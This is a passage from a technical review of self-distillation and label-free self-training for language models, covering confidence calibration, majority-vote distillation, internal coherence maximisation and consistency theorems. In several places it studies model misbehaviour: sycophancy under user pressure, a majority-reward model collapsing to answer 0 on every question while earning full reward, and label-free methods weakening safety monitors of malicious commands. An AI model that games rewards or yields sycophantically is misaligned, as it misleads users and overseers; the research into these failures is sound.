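The table compares each method's gap and expected calibration error (ECE) with and without the repair. A negative gap means the model is underconfident.

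| Model, task and method | Gap without CaOPD | Gap with CaOPD | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry, SDFT | 48.1 | −11.8 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry, SDPO | 12.9 | −3.3 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools, SDFT | 32.0 | −0.7 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools, SDPO | 31.1 | −5.7 | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry, SDFT | 43.0 | 8.1 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
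| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry, SDPO | 31.9 | 22.7 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools, SDFT | 30.5 | 17.0 | 0.304 | 0.177 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools, SDPO | 30.5 | 11.0 | 0.314 | 0.180 |

CaOPD lowered the ECE in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. RLCR is a reinforcement learning method that penalises misplaced confidence directly. It gave Qwen a similar ECE on chemistry (0.143), but accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for CaOPD with SDPO.

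In one example, a user asked for a Bible verse. Both an SDFT model and a CaOPD model called the right tool but included unnecessary settings, which counted as a mistake. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00, and the CaOPD model stated 0.10. An agent could treat such a low confidence as a reason to ask a person before acting.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy makes the repair look better than it is. With SDFT, Qwen's gap on the tool task is almost zero, but its ECE is still 0.228, so the model must be too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others. The confidence target is also the same for every answer to a given question. If the student is right in three of eight attempts, the target is 0.375 for its right and wrong answers alike.

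Some repaired models are clearly underconfident. Qwen with SDFT had a stated confidence of 38.2% on chemistry but was right half the time. Olmo, trained on chemistry and then on tools, had a stated confidence of 42.7% on the tool task but was right 67.6% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model had a stated confidence of about 30% at an accuracy of about 58%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as faithfully reflecting its limits. One possible cause is that they sampled the training attempts with more randomness than the test answers. More random answers are usually wrong more often, which would make the confidence targets too low.

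CaOPD depends on a verifier. Zhang and colleagues say this adds no new requirement, since SDPO already uses a verifier and SDFT uses demonstrations. This is only partly true for SDFT, because a demonstration provides one good answer but no way to grade others.

They also tested a variant without a verifier. The teacher sees the solution and writes a reference answer, and the target is the share of the student's answers that agree with it. A student that gives the same wrong answer eight times gets a target of zero if the teacher's answer is right. For Qwen with SDFT, the ECE was 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tools, almost as low as with a verifier. But the teacher's context still contained a known good answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works without outside information.

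### Losing expressions of doubt

A model also expresses uncertainty while it reasons, with words such as "wait" and "maybe". A model that doubts a step may find a mistake in it. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in the answers of R1-Distill-7B, a DeepSeek reasoning model, to 100 hard maths problems.

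| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct, % | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

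When the model could see the full solution, it expressed doubt less often per token as well as in total, so shorter answers explain only part of the drop. This is reasonable for a model that can see the solution, but it becomes a problem when a student without the solution learns to do the same.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without the full solution in view. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 54.8% before training. It fell to 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20.2% after training on answers written with it. Every training answer was correct, so filtering for correctness would not have prevented the loss of accuracy.

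On-policy training caused a similar loss. With the full solution as context, SDPO lowered the model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. With only the final write-up as context, the loss was smaller, but the student still ended below its starting point. A teacher that was slowly updated to follow the student did worse than a frozen one, probably because the student's growing confidence fed back into the teacher. But in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, a slowly updated teacher did slightly better.

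To test whether losing the ten words that express doubt lowers accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during GRPO. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. Suppressing doubt can therefore reduce accuracy by itself, although the penalty may also have disrupted useful reasoning around those words.

They suggest that the harm depends on how varied the problems are. The chemistry data SDPO does well on has only six main question types, and a model that practises the same few types has less need to reconsider. When they trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, with answers up to eight times shorter. But its accuracy on new problems fell, most of all with the smallest training sets.

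### Losses in thinking models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length, with a full solution in the teacher's context. All five got worse on average across three maths competitions. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, which Robert and Qader's August 2026 review gives as the upper end for such models. OLMo-7B-Think fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

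Short training answers cannot explain the whole loss. The models trained on answers of up to 4,096 tokens but could use almost 39,000 in the tests, so training might have made them worse at long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues tested this with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, and the same limit on training answers. This teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 39.2% when it was not given the solution, but lowered the score to 35.0% when it was.

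The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed to reason at length. The trained models matched or outperformed the originals with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but matched or underperformed them with a limit of 32,000 or more.

Kaur and colleagues looked for an explanation by examining "forks", points where no next token has a probability of 25% or more and the reasoning could go several ways. In Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the median share of the teacher's predictions that were forks fell from about 8% to 3.5% when the teacher saw the full solution. Seeing the solution also made the training signal penalize words of reconsideration such as "wait", so training makes these words less likely even when the student needs to stop and check.

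The teacher's certainty does not always make it a better guide. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compares continuations that a student preferred with ones that the teacher preferred, starting from about 150 points where the student's reasoning had gone wrong. Choosing the teacher's preferences raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7B model, but made no clear difference for an 8B model (80.5% against 79.3%).

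But the loss of doubt cannot be the only reason accuracy falls. When Li and colleagues trained thinking students with thinking teachers, accuracy fell by 2.8 points even though the answers grew 18% longer. Across five models, giving the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, the same as giving it the right solution. An unrelated solution doesn't tell the teacher the answer, so some of the damage must come from the way any finished solution changes the teacher's predictions.

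### Comparing the remedies

Robert and Qader propose that the teacher's context helps only if the student could work out the same information in ordinary use. In their robotics example, a driving agent that knows the exact layout of the road can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera image also contains the layout. A student that cannot solve a problem has no similar way to work out the solution. The rule is plausible, but no one has tested all the main kinds of context under the same conditions.

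**Partial hints** leave the teacher with some of the student's uncertainty. One method in the review, AR-OPD, computes the teacher's predictions once with half of the solution and once with all of it, then trains towards a point between them:

$$q = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}})$$

If the half-informed teacher gives "wait" a probability of 10% and the fully informed teacher gives it 1%, the student's target is 4.6%. Training on such targets reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%.

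Giving the teacher only the final answer is less dependable. It did less damage than giving the full solution in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, but more in Li and colleagues'. The length of a hint evidently doesn't reliably predict how much it will distort the teacher.

Another method, Purified OPSD, is meant to remove the distortion itself. It gives a teacher the answer without the problem to estimate how much of the training signal comes from the answer alone, then subtracts that part. Robert and Qader report that the student continued to express uncertainty after this training.

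**Error feedback** targets the steps that went wrong. Kara and Ersoy's step-by-step feedback beat full solutions on accuracy, but it needed a much larger model as critic. Robert and Qader also describe an analysis in which distillation helped mainly on wrong attempts, while on correct ones the teacher added mostly noise. A developer could therefore leave correct attempts out of the loss, though this requires knowing which ones are correct.

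**Joint training** changes the teacher as well. In the off-policy method of Penaloza and colleagues, which trains both at once, the teacher maximises its task reward $R$ minus a penalty for moving away from the student:

$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[p_\theta]\big)$$

$\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A teacher that jumped straight to a conclusion would be penalised, because the student, which lacks the extra information, would assign the jump a low probability.

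With Qwen3-8B, joint training raised success on a travel-planning test from 23.6% to 41.1%, compared with 37.5% for the on-policy version. That lead is uncertain because the joint result varied by about seven points between runs. Joint training's stability is better supported, since it was the worst of the method's three versions in only one of 16 settings. Penaloza and colleagues did not measure confidence, and their teacher still receives information that the student lacks. A developer who uses joint training would therefore have to check the student's stated confidence separately. If a verifier is available, the developer could correct that confidence with measured success rates, as CaOPD does.

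## Using agreement among the model's own answers

Most contexts that improve a teacher come from outside the model, but the strictest form of self-distillation uses only a list of questions. The model can answer each question several times, and a solution that reaches the most common answer can replace a reference solution. The model then learns the answer it gives most often. Agreement among the answers can also serve as a target for the model's stated confidence.

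### Distilling the majority's solution

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, adapted the OPSD algorithm to work this way and called the result U-OPSD. For each maths problem:

1. The student writes eight solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. A solution that runs out of space before reaching an answer has no vote.
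3. If fewer than half of the eight solutions agree, or if no finished solution disagrees, training skips the problem.
4. The frozen teacher receives the longest solution that reached the majority answer.
5. The teacher scores the tokens of solutions that reached other answers, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using forward KL.

Suppose a model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount reduced it to £80. The right answer is £80 / 0.8 = £100, but it is easy to add 20% of £80 by mistake and get £96. Of the model's eight solutions, five reach £100, two reach £96 and one runs out of space, so agreement is 5/8. The teacher is given a solution that divides by 0.8, then scores an attempt that begins "20% of 80 is 16". It will probably favour a different first step, and the student learns to avoid the mistake.

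Now suppose five solutions reach £96 and two reach the correct answer, £100. Agreement is still 5/8, so training goes ahead as before. This time the teacher is given a faulty solution, and it scores the two correct solutions but not the five wrong ones. This pushes the student away from the right method.

Of the 64 training problems that Li, Wang and colleagues checked against an answer key, 94% passed the threshold, and the majority answer was correct on 86.7% of those. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) avoids wrong majorities by using a checker to pick out a correct solution, but this requires an answer key.

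The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards attempts that match the majority answer.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL, no answers | GRPO, correct answers | OPSD, reference solutions | U-OPSD, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 41.0 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 43.6 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
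| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 74.9 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76.1 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 67.0 | – | – | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 75.8 | – | – | 76.3 | 77.5 |

U-OPSD matched or beat OPSD in every row, but its leads are less certain than they look. Li, Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the test problems and have not yet repeated the runs with other random seeds. In a later experiment with the same default settings, Qwen3-8B scored 57.1%, which differs from its earlier score by 2.8 points, more than its lead over OPSD. The safer conclusion is that majority solutions worked about as well as reference solutions here.

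They also varied the threshold. Accuracy was 58.6% when 30% of the solutions had to agree, 57.1% at 50%, and 44.4% at 90%. With eight solutions, a 90% threshold requires all of them to agree, which leaves no disagreement to train on. The 90% model was therefore in effect untrained, so its score can't be used to judge whether strong majorities make better teachers.

### Where a majority helps and where it harms

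A closely related method, CANON, gives a better picture of when majorities help. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, sample 32 solutions, show the teacher one that reached the majority answer, and train on all 32. They trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. To find out what the teacher used, they varied its context:

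| Teacher's context | AMC (competition maths), % | GPQA (graduate science), % |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| A placeholder with no content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| The majority answer alone | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| A majority solution to another question | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| A majority solution to this question | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| A solution that matches the answer key | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The solution's content mattered here, whereas Ichihara and colleagues found that an unrelated solution worked as well or better. On the science questions, a correct solution also raised the score by eight points more than a majority solution did.

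Gkountouras and colleagues then sorted 1,493 results on individual questions by the untrained model's most common answer:

| Most common answer before training | Number of results | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with under half of the votes | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, with under half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

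The loss in the last row looks small partly because the model had little accuracy to lose, as it already got these questions wrong at least half the time. The first row helps explain why strict thresholds do badly. When Gkountouras and colleagues skipped questions where the leading answer had less than half the votes, accuracy on AMC fell from 76.5% to 72.1%, because this removed the questions that gain most.

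### Labels that predict one another

Voting compares answers to a single question. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for agreement across questions. The model has to judge statements, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". ICM searches for a set of true and false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

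$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p_0\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label on statement $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The labels false, true, false, true all fit one idea of harmlessness, so the model can guess any of them from the other three. The labels false, true, true, false are also free of contradiction, but they don't fit a single idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the first set and 0.5 in the second, the scores at $\alpha = 50$ are about −21 and −139.

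The second term is meant to stop the search from labelling every statement "true", which would also make the labels easy to predict. The penalty is weak, because a contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two, so the search also repairs contradictions directly. It starts from eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

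| Task | ICM's labels, % | Reference labels, % | GPT-4o's labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The figures are accuracies of fine-tuned Llama models. The reference labels are ground truth except on Alpaca, where a single human rater gave each label. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM can bring out an ability that training on human labels would have missed.

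Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM, instead of human raters, to label 5,000 pairs of responses for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They still trained a reward model on the labels and used it for reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

### Where mutual prediction fails

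ICM can only find ideas that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model was asked which poem was better, with no hint about the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the main results. It tested a method that needs much less compute, which reuses the model's predictions as examples in the next prompt and removes contradictions. With about 2,000 training examples, this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000, correct labels added roughly ten more points, while the label-free methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed. Labels can teach the model something new when there are many of them,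 but a small set may mainly show it what the task is.

They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaks information. Its consistency rule forces two answers to have the same label whenever their correct labels match, so the label of one obvious answer can determine the labels of several hard ones. They had trouble reproducing ICM too. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without the correct labels would not have known when to stop.

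The same group tested harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), using the lower-compute method in place of ICM, alongside several others. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy because their labels partly followed the character's opinion. Labels based on that opinion can be as consistent with each other as labels based on truth. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and most of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

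The methods were also nearly as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, methods that relied on those examples became poor at recognising malicious commands. This matters for safety monitoring, where nearly all the available examples are harmless.

### Rewarding agreement directly

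TTRL uses the majority answer to compute a reward instead of putting it in a teacher's context. An attempt gets 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. Related methods reward confidence, for example by giving higher rewards to answers whose next-token distributions have low entropy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards of both kinds and found that they all helped at first and later did harm.

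Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the simplest case, with two possible answers and three attempts per question. If the model gives answer A with probability $p$, the average push on A's logit is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is +0.048, and at $p = 0.4$ it is −0.048. The leading answer gains probability whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a reward of this kind, the leading answer's probability approaches 1 as training continues.

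Training this way can make a model sure of its mistakes, but it can also lead the model to give the same answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority reward. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All of its attempts agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

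Ding attributes this to weights that many questions share. Suppose one weight makes the answer 0 slightly more likely everywhere. Every question can push on that weight, while a weight that matters to only one question gets a small share of the training. Adding questions makes each one slower to settle on its own answer, which gives the shared preference more time to spread. In Ding's model, collapse begins above a critical number of questions,

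$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_{\text{start}})}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias and $\lambda$ the strength of the shared weight. $F_{\max}$ is the largest possible push (0.096), and $F_{\text{start}}$ is the push at the start of training. If the model starts out giving its preferred answers 70% of the time instead of 60%, the critical number rises about fivefold.

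Removing the shared direction from a small network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the explanation. The formula is less useful for predicting how a real network will behave, because the shared influence changes during training. Ding also cites a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

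No fixed number of training steps is safe for every model. In experiments by He and colleagues, the timing of collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. When Gkountouras and colleagues ran TTRL on 339 problems, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 32.5% to 41.4% by step 220, then fell to 39.4% by the end. Choosing to stop at step 220 would have required an answer key. Agreement among the model's own answers cannot replace that key. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a model whose agreement rose faster when rewards were based on majority answers than when they were based on correct answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

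Distillation from majority solutions has looked more stable, but only in short runs with a frozen teacher. CANON trains for a single pass through the questions, and a third pass with new solutions reversed some of its gains. When Gkountouras and colleagues used the student's current weights for the teacher, training collapsed within a few steps.

### Rewarding surprise instead

Rewarding the majority answer is a poor remedy for sycophancy. If a user insists on a false claim and most of the model's answers give in, those answers are rewarded. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces the majority reward with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed for surveys whose correct answers are unknown. It favours answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

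The model answers a true-or-false question many times. Each response $i$ gives an answer $a_i$ and a prediction $y_i$ of how the whole group will answer. Its reward is

$$r_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}(a_i)}{\bar{y}(a_i)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{x}\,\|\,y_i)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the actual share of each answer and $\bar{y}$ is the geometric mean of the predictions. The first term rewards surprisingly common answers, and the second penalises bad predictions.

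Suppose a user insists that a false claim is true. Six of ten responses say "true" and four say "false", but all ten predict that 80% will say "true". The first term is $\log(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$ for "true" and $\log(0.4/0.2) = +0.69$ for "false". The second term is −0.10 for all ten responses. Training therefore favours "false", although it is the minority answer.

Mytsyk and colleagues used this reward in GRPO. The share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method did about as well as two methods that train on correct answers and better than a third, but it took much more computation.

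They also prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one. The proof treats each response as a rational agent with its own private evidence, which is a strong assumption about samples from a single model. "Honest" means faithful to the model's own belief, so mistakes that the model believes can survive training. The rule can even favour wrong answers if they are more common than the group predicts, for example when 90% of responses are right but the group predicts 95%. If every response is sycophantic and predicts that all the others will be too, they all score zero and the model learns nothing.

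The predictions may not be the main reason the serum works. A simpler rule that rewards rare answers more, without using predictions, also reduced sycophancy, while two versions of the serum without a rarity bonus did not. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bonus drives the effect. They tested this on only one dataset, and the bonus could do harm on questions where the model's rare answers are usually mistakes.

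### Which tasks suit agreement

Agreement works best when a question has one short answer, the model can often find it, and its mistakes are scattered. Five solutions that reach £100 will then outvote three that reach £96, £64 and £400. A simple measure of this is how much more accurate the majority answer is than a single answer. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the order of these gaps matches the order of CANON's gains exactly:

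| Test | Single answer, % | Majority of 32, % | Gap | Gain from CANON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| AMC | 66.0 | 83.1 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 62.1 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 56.7 | 24.2 | 12.1 |

Measuring the gap requires a sample of questions with known answers, but a few hundred may be enough to decide whether to train on thousands of questions without known answers.

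Agreement works poorly for common misconceptions, because the model's wrong answers agree with one another. It also works poorly for questions of conduct. If a model helps with a harmful request in seven attempts out of ten, the majority answer is to help, and training on that answer would make the model refuse less often. A developer would first have to make refusal the majority response, for example by adding a safety instruction, but this brings back the outside judgement that agreement was meant to replace.

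Agreement is harder to measure in open-ended writing, because two good letters of advice rarely match word for word. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest choosing the response most similar to the others, but leave this to future work. The most typical response may also just be the blandest.

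## What can be proved about self-training

Self-distilled students sometimes outperform their teachers and sometimes end up worse than they started. Theory can help explain both outcomes, but there is little of it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) notes that most guarantees for self-training cover simplified cases such as linear models. A few newer theorems apply to language models, and each depends on an assumption about how the model already behaves.

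### The teacher's ceiling

If a student matches a frozen teacher perfectly, the KL divergence between them is zero, and both give every answer with the same probability. The student is then exactly as accurate, safe and sycophantic as the teacher. Sampling more answers from that teacher or training for longer can't make the student better than the teacher, because both only bring the student closer to it.

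Real students match their teachers only approximately. Let $R(y)$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far the two average scores can differ:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}[R(y)]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T)}$$

The divergence here is measured over whole answers. A student that beats its teacher by 10 percentage points must differ from it by at least 0.02 nats per answer, which averages only 0.00004 nats per token over 500 tokens. So even a student that follows its teacher closely could do better, as Ye and colleagues' students did, or worse by just as much.

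Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) state in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model training on its own outputs cannot create information it did not already contain. The developer can add information by putting a worked solution in the teacher's context.

Two things can raise the ceiling without new information. The first is averaging the model's predictions over several versions of a prompt. Suppose a question about Australia's capital has three equally common wordings. On two of them, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.2, and on the third it gives Canberra 0.3 and Sydney 0.5. A student that learns the average gives Canberra 0.5 and Sydney 0.3 on all three. Its sampled answers are still right half the time, but its most probable answer is now right on every wording instead of two out of three.

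Further rounds can also help. A student that refuses harmful requests 90% of the time without the safety principles might refuse 97% of the time with them, which would make it a better teacher for the next round. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because Wang and colleagues found that a trained student can do worse when given the original context again. A second round would then start with a worse teacher.

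Most proofs about repeated rounds of self-training assume that something checks the model's answers. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that trains only on answers that earn a reward. As the model improves, more of its answers pass, so the next round has more training data. The gains eventually level off. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proof that the checker's accuracy limits how much the model can improve.

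### Moving to the nearest consistent model

Averaging over wordings has a stronger justification than the Canberra example suggests. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to prompts that should mean the same thing, such as a sentence in the active voice and its passive version. They find the coherent model $\hat p$ closest to a starting model $p_0$. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line.

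Their theorem compares both models with an ideal model $p^*$, which nobody needs to know. If the ideal is coherent too, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p^*, \hat p)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(p^*, p_0)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat p, p_0)\big]$$

where the averages are over prompts. $D$ can be any Bregman divergence, a family of measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. The last term is the distance the model moved, so the error falls by at least that much.

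The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. A mixture of two coherent models is also coherent, so the set of coherent models is convex. If $\hat p$ is the point in this set closest to $p_0$, the line from $\hat p$ to $p_0$ makes an angle of at least 90° with the line from $\hat p$ to any other point in the set, including the ideal. The line from $p_0$ to the ideal is therefore the longest side of the triangle formed by these three points.

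For example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 on one wording and 0.4 on another, and both wordings are equally common. In squared distance, the nearest coherent model gives A 0.6 on both. If A is right and the ideal is 0.9 on both, the error before projection is

$$(0.9-0.8)^2 + (0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.26$$

and the error afterwards is $2 \times (0.9-0.6)^2 = 0.18$. The drop of 0.08 equals the squared distance the model moved, $0.2^2 + 0.2^2$.

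A developer could approximate this projection by sampling answers to both wordings and fine-tuning the model to give the same mixture of answers to each. Minimising reverse KL to both distributions would give A a probability of about 0.62 instead of 0.6. Even if training only narrows the gap, to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the error still falls to 0.20.

The theorem assumes that the developer has correctly judged which prompts are equivalent. Suppose the two wordings should get different answers, and the ideal is 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The starting model's error is then only 0.02, but projection raises it to 0.18 by removing a difference that should be there.

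Mohri and colleagues also work out how far the ideal can be from coherent while projection is still sure to help. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared distance from the ideal to the nearest coherent model, and $D$ the squared distance the starting model moves when projected. The change in error is at most $-D + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon D}$, so projection is sure to help if $\varepsilon < D/4$. With two equally common wordings, the ideal answers must differ by less than half as much as the model's answers do. The model's answers differ by 0.4 in the example, so an ideal of 0.9 and 0.8 is close enough, and the error falls from 0.17 to 0.13. With an ideal of 0.9 and 0.3, $\varepsilon$ is 0.18 and the formula allows the error to rise by up to 0.16, which is the actual increase.

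The tolerance is much smaller for KL divergence, which grows very quickly when a model gives a low probability to something that is likely under the ideal. If every probability is at least 1%, the same formula guarantees an improvement only when $\varepsilon$ is less than $D/40{,}000$. That is a worst case, but it means a developer who treats slightly different prompts as equivalent gets little assurance from the theorem about KL divergence.

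Training on a finite sample of prompts weakens the guarantee further. The model closest to the starting model on the sample may be farther from the ideal one overall, so the general finite-sample bound includes an extra term for this mismatch.

### Copying the clean prompt is a bet

The consistency training that Chua, Irpan and their colleagues used moves the model's answers on the wrapped prompt to match its answers on the clean prompt, rather than averaging the two. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 on the clean prompt and 0.4 on the wrapped prompt, the trained model gives A 0.8 on both.

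| Ideal probability of A (clean, wrapped) | Error before training | Error after projection (0.6 on both) | Error after copying the clean prompt (0.8 on both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Copying works much better than projection when the clean answer is close to the ideal. In the second row, the evidence for and against A is evenly balanced. The model gives A too high a probability on the clean prompt, and copying carries this error over to the wrapped prompt. If both prompts should get the same answer, copying reduces the error only when the ideal is closer to the clean answer than to the wrapped one, which here means above 0.6.

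The projection theorem therefore doesn't justify consistency training as developers practise it. Developers assume, from what they know about the cue, that the model responds better to the clean prompt. This assumption is often right, and a small set of questions with known answers is enough to test it.

### No guarantee on every measure at once

A model can move closer to the ideal on one measure of error and farther from it on another. Mohri and colleagues show this with a model that always gives answer 1 on the first wording and answer 2 on the second, when the ideal is answer 2 on both. One measure puts extra weight on the probability of answer 1 on the first wording, and the other on the probability of answer 2 on the second.

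A cautious developer might pick the coherent model that stays closest to the starting model on whichever measure is less favourable. In this example, that model gives each answer half the time. If the extra weight is 13 times the normal weight, the error on the second measure rises from 1 for the starting model to 2 for the new one. This happens because the second measure gives the extra weight to the second wording, on which the starting model was perfect and the new model is not.

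The only coherent model that can guarantee improvement on every measure in a broad family is the plain average of the original model's answers to the equivalent prompts. If the network cannot represent that average, no other coherent model will give the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if, on some measure in the family, the average of two predictions can have a larger error than the average of their two errors.

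KL divergence and squared distance don't have this problem, so the results don't contradict the original theorem. But the results matter to a developer who cares much more about some prompts than others. If a model reliably refuses dangerous requests when they are worded one way, making it consistent across wordings may make those refusals less reliable, and an average over all prompts could hide the loss.

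### Sharpening what the model already rates highly

Consistency compares the answers to different prompts, but a model can also improve its answers to a single prompt if it is better at rating them than at writing them. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. The model rates possible answers, and training concentrates its probability on the ones it rates most highly. They mainly study the simplest rating, the probability that the starting model gives to a whole answer:

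$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

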